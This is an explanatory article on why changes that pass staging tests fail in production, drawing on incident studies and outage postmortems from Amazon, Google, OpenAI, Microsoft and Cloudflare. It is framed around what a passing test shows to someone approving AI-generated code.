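# Why software changes pass in staging and fail in production, and what this means for approving AI-generated changes

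## What is a staging environment, and what does passing in it show?

A staging environment is a copy, usually a smaller one, of a live software system, which engineers call production. Engineers try out changes in the copy before releasing them to users. Companies that run websites, payment services or cloud computing commonly keep at least one staging environment, and large ones keep several. Engineers expect a change that works in staging to work in production, and it usually does. But operators have published many accounts of outages in which a change passed its tests and then failed in production, and careless testing explains only some of them.

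People rely more on this reasoning now that AI models write a large share of new software. A person who must approve an AI's change may have little to go on beyond a successful run in an isolated copy. Meta's *Trust But Canary* (2026), a podcast episode about how the company releases changes to its settings, starts from the premise that AI speeds up developers and so increases the need for safeguards. How much a successful run shows depends on what the copy leaves out, which is easiest to see in an ordinary change by a human developer.

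### From one laptop to every customer

Suppose an online shop wants to let customers attach a gift note to an order. A developer adds a field for the note to the checkout page, to the program that saves orders in the database, and to the program that prints packing slips in the warehouse. The developer does this work on their own machine, where a mistake cannot harm customers.

The earliest automated checks are unit tests. Each one runs a small piece of a program by itself, such as the function that turns a completed form into an order. It usually replaces the database and other services with stand-ins, called mocks, that return prepared answers. This makes unit tests fast and useful for testing rare errors, since a mock can produce on demand an error that the real database might produce once a year. But unit tests cannot expose a developer's mistaken belief about the real database, because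 the developer has built the same belief into the mock. Integration tests can expose it because they join the pieces and call real services. For the shop, such a test places an order with a gift note, fetches the order again and checks that the note is still there.

In an account that Amazon's cloud computing business submitted to the American standards agency NIST (AWS, 2021), the engineer Clare Liguori explains that a second engineer must review every change before it can move through the pipeline, the automated sequence that tests and releases software. Reviewers check whether the code is correct and whether the team could undo the change later. This review is the last human approval. After it, software advances or stops the change automatically, typically with nobody watching.

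The pipeline next installs the change in environments that Amazon calls alpha and beta, where tests check that it works, and then in gamma, which corresponds to staging elsewhere. Gamma has the same monitoring, alarms and installation method as production, and simulated customers use it continuously. It is not fully separate from production, because a service in gamma typically calls the production versions of services that other teams own.

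Staging can also show whether old and new versions work together. An online shop with twenty servers replaces the program on a few at a time so that it can stay open, and for a while both versions handle orders. A customer might add a gift note through a new server and then correct the delivery address through an old one. If the old version saves only the fields it recognises, it deletes the note. AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments*, by the Amazon engineer Sandeep Pokkunuri, therefore recommends that programs preserve fields they do not recognise.

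After staging, a change goes to a canary, a small share of production that receives it before the rest. Google's *Canarying Releases* defines canarying as a partial, time-limited deployment and its evaluation, in which engineers or software compare the canary with the unchanged remainder. In the chapter's example, a faulty version that fails 20% of requests and receives 5% of the traffic adds failures to 1% of all requests. At 10,000 requests an hour, the shop would see 100 failures instead of 2,000. Those 100 would still be real failures in production, so Google's *Testing for Reliability* says a canary isn't really a test and calls it "structured user acceptance".

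If the canary looks healthy, a staged rollout sends the change to growing shares of production, with checks between steps. In each region, Amazon's pipelines start with a single machine or its equivalent, which handles at most about a tenth of the region's requests, and wait at least an hour before continuing. Because some damage is slow to appear, they also wait at least twelve hours after the first region and two to four hours after each later group of regions. A typical change reaches every region in four or five business days.

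### Ways back

A rollback returns a system to the version or settings it had before a change. At Amazon, alarms on measures such as the rate of failed requests start rollbacks automatically, often before the engineer on duty has begun to respond. A rollback restores the program but leaves the data as it is. If the shop goes back to the old version on Friday, Thursday's orders still contain gift notes, which the old program has to handle. Willison (2022) quotes a paper in which engineers of DynamoDB, an Amazon database, warn that the state after a rollback may differ from the state before the release, and that testing often misses the rollback procedure.

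Pokkunuri's remedy is to release such changes in two steps. The first version can read the new format but still writes the old one. Some days later, once every server has that version, the team releases a second version that writes the new format. The team can then safely undo the second step, but it can no longer undo both.

A team can also undo a change with a feature flag, a setting that turns part of a program on or off without a new release. *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)* (Hodgson, 2017) describes a team that turns on a new feature in production for its own staff, then for a random 1% of users, then for everyone. If the feature causes trouble, the team can turn it off without a rollback, an advantage that AWS's *Implement change* also notes. The shop could install its gift-note code on Monday with the flag off and turn the flag on a week later. The tests that accompany the installation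 may then show little about what happens when the code first runs.

### Code, configuration, data and infrastructure

The gift note began as a change to code, the instructions that make up the program. The flag is part of the configuration, the values the program reads that control how it behaves, such as the maximum length of a note. Data is what the system stores and handles, such as orders and prices. A script that adds an empty note to a million old orders changes data but not the shop's code. Infrastructure is the machines, networks and storage the system runs on, so moving the order database to a larger machine is an infrastructure change.

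A mistake in any of these can stop the shop from working. AWS therefore gives a typical service separate pipelines for its code, infrastructure and configuration, with similar precautions in each. *Failures and Fixes* (Sillito and Kutomi, 2020) studied thirty incidents through interviews and public reports, and found that configuration changes were just as risky as code changes but were often tested and released less carefully. One operator could push configuration worldwide in seconds, while its code went out one region at a time over hours or days.

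Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic between websites and their visitors, had the same arrangement in late 2025. New software went first to employees, then to growing percentages of customers, and was rolled back automatically if something looked wrong. Configuration changes instead reached 90% of servers within seconds. On 18 November, a faulty configuration change disrupted the network for about two hours and ten minutes, and on 5 December another cut off 28% of the applications behind the network for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) traces both outages to the faster release of configuration changes.

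Cloudflare built the fast route deliberately, to respond to attackers. Both changes served that purpose, but the company conceded that it rarely needs such speed. In a second post, *Code Orange* (May 2026), Cloudflare announced that most internal configuration changes now go out gradually, with health checks and automatic rollback. The November change also shows that the categories are loose, because Cloudflare used "configuration" for a data file that software generated automatically, rather than a setting someone had edited by hand.

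### Control planes, latent defects and triggers

Large systems are also divided into a data plane, which serves users' requests, and a control plane, which configures and manages the data plane. The terms come from network routers, according to AWS's *Control planes and data planes*. In the shop, the servers that show products and take orders form the data plane. The internal site where staff add servers and turn feature flags on and off is the control plane. If that site crashes, customers can still buy, but staff cannot switch off a gift-note feature that is causing trouble. AWS considers control planes more likely to fail, as they have more moving parts. Their failures can also spread, since one wrong instruction from a control plane may alter every server in the data plane.

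A latent defect is a fault that causes no harm, sometimes for months, until an event or change, called the trigger, activates it. Suppose the shop's packing-slip program has room for 200 characters and crashes on anything longer. The checkout page limits notes to 200 characters, so every test passes. A year later, someone raises the limit to 500 in the settings. The first note over 200 characters crashes the packing-slip program, and the warehouse stops. The new limit is the trigger, but the defect has been in the packing-slip program for a year, so someone checking only the settings file would see nothing wrong with the change.

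One example is Google's outage on 12 June 2025, described in the part of the company's report that Willison (2025) reproduces. Google had rolled out new code region by region for Service Control, a system that checks customers' quotas. The faulty part never ran during that rollout because only a certain kind of policy change would activate it. When such a change came, it contained blank fields. Google's databases copied it around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed in every region. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* reports the company's claim that with a feature flag the fault "would have been caught in staging". But a flag controls when code runs and for whom, so someone would still have had to test a policy with blank fields in staging to trigger the fault.

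### What a pass shows

When the gift note passes in staging, the shop learns only that the change behaved acceptably for the inputs its engineers tried, in that environment, at that time. Engineers try the inputs they can think of; in Increment's *I test in prod*, the engineer Charity Majors describes testing as a check for known, past and predictable failures. The test environment can also differ from production. Sillito and Kutomi describe a team whose test system kept its cache, a store of recently used data, on the local machine, while production spread the cache over several machines. The code that read data back from the shared cache was defective, but it never ran in testing. In another incident they describe, new code filled the disks with log messages, but only after longer than the test had lasted.

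Even the meaning of "acceptably" depends on what someone decided to measure. If a gift note disappears from an order without producing an error message, an alarm based on the error rate won't detect the problem.

According to Google, failing tests generally prove that a system is unreliable, but passing tests don't necessarily prove that it is reliable. A pass in staging shows that a change will work in production only if none of the remaining differences between the two environments matters to that change. Tests in staging can't establish this by themselves, because they all run in only one of the two environments.

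Pokkunuri gives two examples of the premise failing at Amazon. In one, each service in the test environment had a single server, so old and new versions never ran together. In the other, there were several servers, but the team updated them all at once to save time, so again the versions never ran together. Both changes passed every test and caused errors in production. AWS now uses several servers behind each service in its test environments and updates them the same way as in production.

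That single-server environment would have been perfectly adequate for a correction to a spelling mistake on the checkout page. It was useless for finding out whether two versions could share data. Engineers use the word parity for the degree to which staging matches production, and they disagree about how much of it is worth paying for, but no single grade for parity can settle whether a particular pass is good evidence. One has to ask what the change depends on, and whether staging differs there. Five kinds of difference deserve separate attention:

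- Size and traffic: the shop's staging environment may have two servers and a trickle of artificial orders, while production has hundreds of servers and a sale in progress.
- Settings and versions: the limit on gift notes may be 200 characters in one place and 500 in the other, or the two may run different releases of the same database.
- Data: staging may contain a few thousand tidy, invented orders, and production ten years of real ones, some from programs that the shop has long since retired.
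- The date: a test in March does not show what the program will do on 29 February, or on the day a security certificate expires.
- The state of the system after a crash: staging normally starts in good order, whereas production may have to restart with empty caches while impatient customers reload the page.

### Postmortems as evidence

Most of what outsiders know about these differences comes from postmortems, which are operators' written accounts of an outage, its effects and causes, and the repairs meant to prevent another. Google's *Postmortem Culture* lists common reasons for writing one, including data loss and user-visible downtime beyond a set threshold. Google wants its postmortems to be blameless because it believes people who fear punishment will hide what happened. Senior engineers review the drafts, partly to check whether they explain the cause in enough depth.

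Public postmortems have gaps, but better evidence would be hard to get. No company will bring down its live service to find out what its staging environment lacks, and outsiders can't inspect either system. Sillito and Kutomi looked through 584 incident reports to find fifteen with enough detail for their study. Most of the reports explained the cause and the repair, often because the operator wanted to reassure its users, but left out how engineers had noticed and investigated the problem. The cause matters most for working out why a change passed in staging and failed in production. However, published accounts cover notable outages more than ordinary ones, and usually only the operator saw what happened.

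## How often do tested changes cause outages?

Someone studying outages wants to know what share of them followed a change that had passed its tests. Someone deciding whether to approve a change needs a different figure, the share of passing changes that go on to cause an outage. People can easily mistake evidence about the first figure for evidence about the second.

Suppose the online shop releases 10,000 changes that passed in staging, and ten of them cause outages. Another shop releases 100 changes that passed, and ten of those also cause outages. If neither shop has any other outages, 100% of the outages at both shops followed a passing test, but only 0.1% of the first shop's passing changes caused an outage, compared with 10% of the second's. Each shop would write ten postmortems, and a reader could not tell from them which shop's passing tests deserved more trust.

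A high share of outages can follow passed tests even when the tests are good. If a pipeline releases only changes that pass, every outage caused by a change follows a pass. Suppose a company with such a pipeline has ten outages, all caused by changes. If ten hardware failures also cause outages, the share falls from 100% to 50%, although the tests are the same. The share also leaves out the changes that staging stopped, because they never led to a postmortem.

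Calculating how often passing changes fail requires the total number of passing changes, which postmortems do not provide. A company can count them in its release records and then check, for instance, whether incidents per change rise after it adopts AI. Even a reliable failure rate of 0.1% would be an average over changes as different as spelling corrections and database migrations. Nor would that rate make outages rare, since a company with fifty releases a day would have one every twenty days on average.

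Published studies of incidents deal with the first share, and most only approach it, by counting how many outages began with a change.

### Outages that began with a change

The highest figure comes from Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis*, which draws on a sample of thousands of the company's postmortems from 2010 to 2017. New versions of programs triggered 37% of the outages and configuration releases another 31%. Changes in users' behaviour came third, at 9%, and hardware triggered 2%. Google lists only the eight most common triggers, and their shares add up to 100%, so it seems to have left any rarer ones out of the total.

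More than two-thirds of these outages therefore began when Google released something. Most of those releases had presumably passed some test, but the published figures do not cover testing. A release can also activate a defect that was already in the system, so knowing the trigger is not enough to locate the fault. Google records root causes separately. Software accounts for 41% of them and failures of the development process for 20%.

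Other collections give lower figures, partly because they count different things. In *Incidents*, Subbu attributes about a third of the impact of one set of incidents to changes, and about half of that third to software deployments. These are shares of total impact rather than of the number of incidents, so one long outage can outweigh many short ones.

In *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?*, Gunawi, Hao and colleagues (2016) searched the web for outages at 32 popular services, including Gmail, Netflix and Dropbox. They found 597 from 2009 to 2015 in news stories and public postmortems, without access to internal records. They could find no cause for 355 of these. Upgrades were the most common known cause, contributing to 54 of the other 242 outages, or 22%. They made up 16% of all known causes, a lower share because one outage could have several causes.

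Gunawi and colleagues write at one point that developers had tested those upgrades, and at another that the software had "presumably" been through thorough tests. Their individual cases are firmer evidence. One update contained a memory fault that appeared only under heavy use. Before an outage of Microsoft's Azure cloud in 2014, engineers had tested a setting on the servers for one kind of storage, but an operator then switched it on for another kind, to which the sound test result did not apply.

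In *How to Fight Production Incidents?* (2022), Microsoft researchers Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues studied severe incidents in a service with hundreds of millions of users. According to Satarin's slides on the study (2023), the service was Microsoft Teams, and code bugs caused 27% of the 152 incidents, deployment errors 13.2% and configuration bugs 12.5%.

These categories do not show how many incidents began with a change, because a bug may be old. Rollbacks ended 22.4% of all the incidents and 47% of those caused by configuration bugs, which suggests that many of the faulty settings were recent. This is only a rough indication, because responders undo recent changes on much weaker evidence than a diagnosis would require, as Hochstein (2026) explains in *Dear researchers*, an engineer's appeal for more study of incidents.

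Testing was the most common suggestion for automation in the Teams postmortems, at about 32% of incidents including configuration tests. But when Ghosh and colleagues sorted the general lessons, better monitoring was more common than better testing, at 15.8% against 9.9%, and more than a third of the incidents had no clear lesson.

The more recent *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examines incidents from June 2020 to February 2024 in Microsoft services that run AI models, rather than failures in AI-written code. Infrastructure caused 27.2% of the severe incidents, configuration 24.5% and code bugs 21.5%. Rollbacks ended 15.2% of them. The study also classifies 35.7% of the incidents as "deployment failure", but this category describes a symptom, such as a customer's model failing to install, and does not measure the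 share caused by faulty releases.

Microsoft did not let the researchers publish the number of incidents, and the study does not cover what tests had come before them. In 14.5% of the incidents, the service produced wrong output without reporting an error, for example because a content filter had blocked a harmless request. A test that looks only for error messages would pass in such a case. Production monitoring also had gaps. People, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in the AI services, compared with 13.7% in Microsoft's other services.

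### What the tests had missed

Sillito and Kutomi studied thirty incidents, which are too few for reliable percentages, but we can learn more about testing from them. Eight engineers described fifteen of the incidents in interviews of about an hour, so the researchers could ask what had happened at each step.

Sillito and Kutomi sorted the incidents by what triggered them. Eleven began when use of the system grew beyond some limit, ten followed a deployment of code or configuration, six followed a failure of hardware or underlying software, and three followed a change to infrastructure or routine maintenance. These categories overlap, since two of the deployments caused trouble by pushing a system past a limit. Two other deployments provide little evidence about whether a tested change can fail, because one team released year-old settings by accident and the other team's installation broke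 down halfway.

The eleven growth incidents are hard to classify when counting outages that followed a passing test. The system had passed its tests, but perhaps years earlier, and people may not have changed anything since. Many teams did not update their tests as production grew. One team monitored processors and disks, but its machines hit a limit on outgoing network traffic that nobody had known about.

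Sillito and Kutomi judge nearly all of the thirty incidents to be at least partly failures of testing. Some happened only after a combination of events that nobody would have thought to test. In one, a wrong setting caused harm only when two processes crashed at almost the same moment. In another, an old, unknown defect in shared software combined with a new configuration that set a time limit far too high, and the service used more and more memory until it failed.

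In other incidents, the right test might have existed but run in the wrong environment, as with the team that tested with only a local cache. Failed cache lookups increased gradually, and error messages appeared in the logs several hours before responses became slow enough to set off an alarm. A check of response times just after the release would probably have passed too.

Test environments also tended not to reproduce what happens after a failure. When a network fault cut one company's services off from their database, some of the services did not recover once the network was back, and engineers had to restart them.

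### Better tests or a bigger staging system?

*Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) gives a strong reason to doubt that staging should be as large as production. The researchers took a random sample of 198 severe failures from the public bug trackers of five open-source systems that store or process data on many machines, including the database Cassandra and the file system HDFS. They read the reports, the developers' discussions and the code, and reproduced 73 of the failures.

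Of the failures, 98% could occur on three machines or fewer, 84% on two or fewer, and 37% on one. Only one failure needed more than 1,024 machines, because it occurred when the number of connections exceeded an operating system limit.

A unit test could reproduce 77% of the failures. Some of these tests check more than a single function. One starts three server processes on one computer, simulates losing contact with a server, writes data during recovery, and then counts the writes to see whether any were lost.

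Developers had tested these systems heavily but missed faults that a small test could expose, because most of the failures (77%) needed more than one event, and in 88% of those the order mattered. In HDFS, for example, a user uploaded a file and added to it, and then an operator connected another machine. Each step was routine, but in that order they left the system unable to make a second copy of the data.

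The 48 worst failures, which affected all or most users, often had simpler causes. In 92% of them, the program had detected a minor error and then handled it wrongly. Simple tests of the error-handling code could have exposed the fault in 58% of the 48. In one case, a cluster of 4,000 machines went down because a developer had written only a "TODO" comment and a log message where the program should have handled the error.

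A larger staging system would have exposed that fault only if the rare error had happened there. A test can cause the error deliberately, on very little hardware. This is a reason for the online shop to test what happens when the packing-slip program stops responding while a customer is adding a gift note. Two hundred more staging servers would be expensive and might never produce that situation.

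However, reproducing a known failure is much easier than finding an unknown one. The researchers could read which events had led to the failure, while a tester looking for it beforehand faces an enormous number of possible sequences of events. Yuan and colleagues accept that failures are more likely to show up on large clusters, which are usually used in more varied ways, so a larger test cluster may help a tester who doesn't know what to look for.

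Timing also makes failures harder to catch in tests. About a quarter of the failures did not occur every time, even with the right events in the right order, so a test could pass on one run and fail on the next. Liu, Lu and colleagues also found timing bugs when they studied hundreds of severe incidents at Azure for *What bugs cause production cloud incidents?*, and Mytton quotes their figure of 13% for such bugs.

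The sample also favours the kind of fault that small tests can find. Bug trackers record software defects, and Yuan and colleagues warn that wrong settings are more likely to come up in user forums. If the shop fills its disks, it will buy more and is unlikely to report a bug in its database. This probably explains much of the difference between the one failure in 198 that needed a large system and the eleven incidents in thirty that began with growth past a limit. The same caution applies to Yuan and colleagues' finding that no failure depended on the particular contents of users' data, because a file system mostly stores data without interpreting it, whereas the shop's programs have to interpret every address and price.

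Better tests on a few machines could therefore catch many production failures. The main exception is failures caused by capacity limits, which operators encounter more often than bug tracker records suggest.

### What operators publish

All these counts depend on what people chose to record. Even inside Microsoft, Ghosh and colleagues had to drop about 35% of the Teams incidents because the postmortems were incomplete. Outsiders see less because, as Uptime Institute's *Annual outage analysis* (2019) found, providers are sometimes very open about failures but more often say little or nothing, and sometimes do not admit to an outage at all. Gunawi and colleagues argued that customers and journalists now force providers to explain themselves, but 355 of the outages in their own study had no stated cause. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) points out that cloud services have no standard reliability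 evaluation like the one American safety agencies provide for cars.

The largest recent public collection of incident reports, *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026), shows the effects of this selection. It contains 950 reports, gathered to test whether AI models can diagnose outages. The researchers considered nine providers and rejected three whose reports mostly had too little detail. They also left out Amazon Web Services, whose reports were thorough but numbered only 17. Atlassian, which makes software for office teams, supplied 429 of the 950. That share reflects how much Atlassian publishes and isn't evidence that its changes fail more often than Amazon's.

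CloudIR-Bench contains no tally of causes and no count of changes that had passed a test. Such a count would be difficult because incident reports can omit whether a change was tested, as its sample report on delayed email in Gmail in April 2022 does. Google's engineers had made a configuration change to improve performance, and they rolled it back after it disrupted the handling of traffic. Google promised to release future changes in stages instead of globally.

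Operators also have a stake in how they describe the causes of outages. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Interesting Learnings from Outages* notes that some companies leave out relevant details they have decided customers should not know. A company that blames a supplier or an unforeseeable combination of events looks better than one that admits to skipping a test. Readers therefore have reason to give more weight to the sequence of events in a postmortem than to the cause it names.

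Honest descriptions can be wrong too, especially early ones. During an outage of the social network Bluesky in April 2026, the company blamed an outside provider on its status page, because an engineer had seen data going missing on the way from a cloud company. The actual cause was a new internal service. It sent requests listing 15,000 to 20,000 items, and each item opened a separate connection, until the servers had no ports left for new ones. A tally of outage causes based on that day's status page would therefore have recorded the wrong cause. Hochstein, who recounts the case, objects to tallies of causes and durations for a different reason, which is that they leave out the details engineers learn from.

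## Why do changes that work on small test systems fail at full scale?

A company that runs thousands of machines will seldom buy thousands more for testing. Yuan and colleagues found that a few machines are enough to expose many faults. A small test system can miss others, because the time and resources some operations need grow faster than the system, and some limits have no effect until the system reaches them.

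### OpenAI's outage of 11 December 2024

OpenAI runs its products on hundreds of clusters, groups of machines managed by a program called Kubernetes. Each machine is called a node. The nodes run the AI models and belong to the data plane. The control plane starts and stops programs on the nodes and provides information about the cluster through its API servers.

OpenAI's postmortem, *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024), explains that in late 2024 the company wanted better measurements of its control planes to help make its services more reliable. On 10 December engineers installed a new telemetry service, which collects such measurements, on a staging cluster. It worked as expected. They approved the change for release the next day, and between 2:51 and 3:20 p.m. Pacific time the pipeline applied it to every cluster.

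The new telemetry service's settings made every node send resource-intensive requests to the API servers, and the work each request required grew with the size of the cluster. In the largest clusters, thousands of nodes did this at once, and the API servers could not keep up. The engineers had worried that the service would take too much processor time and memory from the programs already running, so they checked both in every cluster and adjusted the service's share in each. They did not check the load on the API servers, which a program can overload even when it uses little of its own machine's resources.

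The control plane failure stopped ChatGPT because OpenAI's services found one another through DNS, the system that turns a name into a network address, and DNS in these clusters needed the control plane. The data plane can otherwise run largely without the control plane. Each node also kept a cache of recent DNS answers, so for a while the services used addresses that were out of date but still worked, and users noticed nothing. The cached answers expired over the next twenty minutes, and by then the rollout was under way across the whole fleet. Every lookup then went to the DNS servers, which added to the load on the control plane.

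The caches also kept the rollout checks from catching the problem. OpenAI was monitoring the health of its services during the rollout, and they were still healthy. It had too little monitoring of the clusters themselves, where the damage appeared first. Because the caches delayed the effect on services, even a large staging cluster might have passed a ten-minute test.

Alerts reached the engineers at 3:13, and by the time customers began to notice trouble at 3:16, the engineers knew the cause. The rollout continued until 3:20. The engineers only had to remove the telemetry service, but that required the control plane, which they couldn't access because the API servers were overloaded. They tried three things at once: making clusters smaller, blocking network access to the API servers to stop further resource-intensive requests, and giving the API servers more resources. The first cluster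 recovered at 4:36 and the last at 7:38, more than four hours after the trouble began.

### The arithmetic of a growing cluster

OpenAI did not publish the size of its staging cluster or how much load the requests created, so this example uses invented numbers to show how the same settings can pass in staging and cause a collapse in production. Suppose every node asks once a minute for a list of all the nodes in the cluster. With N nodes, the API servers receive N requests a minute and look up N records for each, for a total of N² records a minute. Suppose also that they can look up a million records a minute before they fall behind.

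| Nodes in the cluster | Records per request | Records per minute | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 0.25% |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 500 | 500 | 250,000 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 100% |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 25,000,000 | 2,500% |

A 5,000-node production cluster has 100 times as many nodes as a 50-node staging cluster, but its API servers handle 10,000 times the load, because they receive 100 times as many requests and each request takes 100 times as much work. Even with 100 times as many API servers, each would carry 100 times the load it had in staging.

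At 50 nodes, the new requests use 0.25% of capacity, too little to notice on a graph. The change would also pass on a 500-node staging cluster, which would cost much more, because the requests would use only 25% of capacity. A company whose largest cluster had 900 nodes could run the service for years at 81% of capacity, then bring the cluster down by adding 100 machines. Its engineers would find no recent software change that explained the failure.

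Reading the code might not help much either. Each node sends one request a minute whatever the size of the cluster, so the code for a single node looks harmless. A reviewer would have to ask how many nodes will run it and what the API servers must do to answer each request.

### A hard limit: Amazon Kinesis, 25 November 2020

When load grows with the square of a cluster's size, operators usually get some warning because the servers slow down as they approach capacity, but they may get none before the cluster reaches a fixed limit. Amazon reached such a limit in Kinesis, a service that processes continuous streams of data for customers and other Amazon services.

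AWS's *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Event in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2020) describes a front-end fleet of many thousands of servers that receives requests and forwards each to the right group of back-end servers. Every front-end server keeps a map of where to send requests, which it builds partly from messages it exchanges with all the other front-end servers. It runs a separate thread, a strand of work that the operating system schedules independently, for each of those servers. In a fleet of N servers, each one needs N − 1 threads to communicate with the others.

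Early on 25 November, Amazon added a fairly small number of servers to the front end, finishing at 3:47 a.m. Pacific time. The existing servers could take up to an hour to detect the new ones, and opened the extra threads as they did. This put every server in the fleet over the thread limit set in the operating system. The servers could no longer finish building their maps, and without a usable map they could not forward requests. The first alarms went off at 5:15 a.m.

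Suppose the limit is 10,000 threads and a server needs 500 for its other work. In a fleet of 9,501 servers, each server is exactly at the limit and runs normally. Adding one more server puts all of them over it. Users see no slowdown as the fleet approaches the limit, so alarms on response times and errors don't go off. Spare servers don't help, because they have the same thread limit and the same number of neighbours. Adding servers, the standard remedy for an overloaded system, causes the failure in this design.

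The engineers suspected the new servers early and began removing them as a precaution, but they were seeing many kinds of error, some of which seemed unrelated. For a time they thought a memory shortage was the most likely cause. They confirmed the real cause at 9:39 a.m. Removing the added servers would bring the fleet back under the limit, but the engineers also had to restart the whole front end. They could restart only a few hundred servers an hour, because a server has little capacity for requests while it builds its map. Kinesis was fully back at 10:23 p.m., about seventeen hours after the first alarms.

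AWS does not mention any staging test, and it is not clear what one would have covered. The trigger was a change in the number of servers, which operators make routinely and may not think to test. An operating system limit also caused the one failure in Yuan and colleagues' sample that needed a large system to occur.

During the outage, some other Amazon services began to fail only because Kinesis was unavailable for so long. Cognito, which handles logins, sends usage data to Kinesis and stores it temporarily when Kinesis is unavailable. The long outage triggered a latent defect in the storage code, the web servers began to stall, and people could not log in to customers' applications. Lambda, which runs customers' programs, was also storing measurements it could not deliver, and after about an hour they took up so much memory that some of those programs failed. Both services would probably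 have passed a test that cut off Kinesis for five minutes.

Amazon's repairs included larger servers, so that the fleet would need fewer of them and each would need fewer threads, and alarms on the number of threads in use. The company also sped up its plan to divide the front end into cells, as it had already done with the back end. Cells are separate groups that stay within a size its engineers have already tested, so the engineers can avoid building a test system as large as production. Dividing a system this way takes a lot of work, which is why Amazon had not finished by November 2020.

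### Microsoft's outage of 12 and 13 November 2026

The machines in a staging environment can also be too small. Users of Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations, connect to it through gateway servers. As Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) recounts from the company's preliminary report, Microsoft installed a Windows fix on these servers in July, and they ran without trouble for more than three months. The fix contained a defect that could make a server freeze under heavy load, especially on newer machines with many processor cores. Microsoft had tested the fix in a laboratory on less powerful machines with fewer cores, and with a different mix of traffic.

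Three things then raised the load on each server. About fifteen hours before the outage, a routine automatic switch moved traffic for Teams, Microsoft's chat and meetings service, onto the gateway that Exchange used. Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service. The third was the peak of the US working day on 12 November. *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (Madory, 2026) takes this sequence from a statement by the Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna and compares it with traffic records from many broadband providers.

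In its preliminary report, Microsoft attributed the missing capacity to an unrelated fault the day before. In the final report of 20 November, Microsoft (2026) attributed it to planned maintenance and added that the three conditions together were within the normal operating range. This makes the failure look more avoidable. A company can't predict when a fault will remove a seventh of its servers, but it plans its own maintenance and can run a load test with that share switched off. Microsoft also specified in the final report that the defect existed only in a configuration that Exchange Online used and standard Windows did not, so a test of standard Windows would have missed it on any machine.

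With 14% of the servers gone, each remaining server has to carry about 16% more load. If Teams added a hypothetical 20% on top of that, each server would be carrying about 40% more than usual, even before the daily peak.

Once some servers froze, the gateway sent their traffic to the healthy ones, as designed, and those froze too. In under two hours, more than 80% had stopped responding. If the remaining fifth had received all the traffic, each server would have received five times its normal share. Microsoft divides its network into partitions that should keep a failure within one region, but they did not contain this one. In Madory's data, Exchange traffic stopped in 32 locations, and half of those had lost more than half their normal traffic within fourteen minutes.

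Rolling back recent changes would not have helped, because the faulty change was four months old. The security engineer Jules Duvivier points out in Stokel-Walker (2026), *Microsoft’s outage started with a fix*, that the engineers had to find the cause and write a repair during the outage. They began installing the repair at 7:20 UTC on 13 November.

Sources disagree about how long the outage lasted. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026), which summarises the final report, puts the impact between 16:20 UTC on 12 November and 16:10 the next day. Redmond's *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* (2026) quotes the same duration, 23 hours and 50 minutes, from the preliminary report. Madory puts the start at 17:35 and the recovery at around 11:20, almost 18 hours later, and Redmond also lost email for nearly 18 hours. The longer figure probably includes the first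 and last customers to have any trouble, while the shorter one covers the hours when most customers had no service.

### Why more processor cores made it worse

Kelly (2026) reports in *Microsoft 365 outage* that Lamanna called the fault a latent defect and traced it to "lock contention". A lock lets only one thread at a time use a piece of shared data. The online shop needs one for its stock count. Without it, if two customers order the last mug at the same moment, two threads may both read that one mug is left, and the shop sells a mug it does not have. With a lock, the second thread waits until the first has read the count, updated it and released the lock. Contention occurs when many threads try to take the same lock at once.

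A processor's cores can run threads at the same time, but only one thread can hold a given lock at a time. Suppose each request takes 10 milliseconds of a core's time and holds the lock for half a millisecond of that. The server can then handle at most 2,000 requests a second, however many cores it has. A test machine with 8 cores can handle only 800 requests a second, which keeps the lock busy 40% of the time. Sending it more traffic won't reveal the lock's limit, because the cores reach theirs first.

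A production server with 64 cores could handle 6,400 requests a second if the lock did not limit it. Above 2,000 requests a second, threads join the queue for the lock faster than they leave it. On most days the server might receive 1,500 and work normally, so the defect could go unnoticed for months.

Extra cores can even reduce the number of requests the server handles, because in many programs a waiting thread keeps checking whether the lock is free. The checks use up processor time and slow down the core that holds the lock, because the cores have to keep passing the same piece of memory back and forth. If this stretched the half millisecond to two milliseconds, the ceiling would fall from 2,000 requests a second to 500, fewer than the laboratory machine could handle. Meanwhile, the waiting requests would fill the server's memory. Microsoft's gateway may have differed in the details,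 but this fits Stokel-Walker's description of competing processes that locked up and exhausted the servers' processors and memory.

In this example, the test would have passed on a thousand 8-core staging servers but could have failed on a single 64-core server with the Exchange configuration and enough realistic traffic. Advice to make staging "bigger" would have been too vague to help Microsoft, because the number of servers mattered less than the number of cores in each.

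### Overload that outlasts its trigger

Outlook and phones try again when the server doesn't respond. In Madory's data, responses from Exchange fell about 73% below their expected level within an hour of the start of the outage, while connection attempts rose to as much as 68% above theirs. Lamanna reported that servers coming back into service received the waiting traffic and stopped responding again.

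*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) gave the name metastable failure to an overload that sustains itself after its trigger has gone. For example, a service might be able to handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receive 800, with clients that retry up to three times if they get no answer in time. If traffic jumps to 1,500 for a few minutes, a queue builds up, and soon the service answers so late that clients have already given up and retried. Every request now produces four attempts, so when traffic drops back to 800, the service still receives 3,200 attempts a second. It runs at full capacity, but almost all of its work goes to attempts that clients have already abandoned.

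At 800 requests a second, this service can therefore be healthy or useless, depending on what happened to it earlier. To restore it, operators must either stop clients from retrying or cut new requests to below 250 a second, because 250 requests with four attempts each use its full capacity. Between 250 and 1,000 requests a second, the service works well but may not recover from a shock. Bronson and colleagues call a system in this range vulnerable. Companies deliberately run systems in this range because leaving three-quarters of their capacity idle is expensive.

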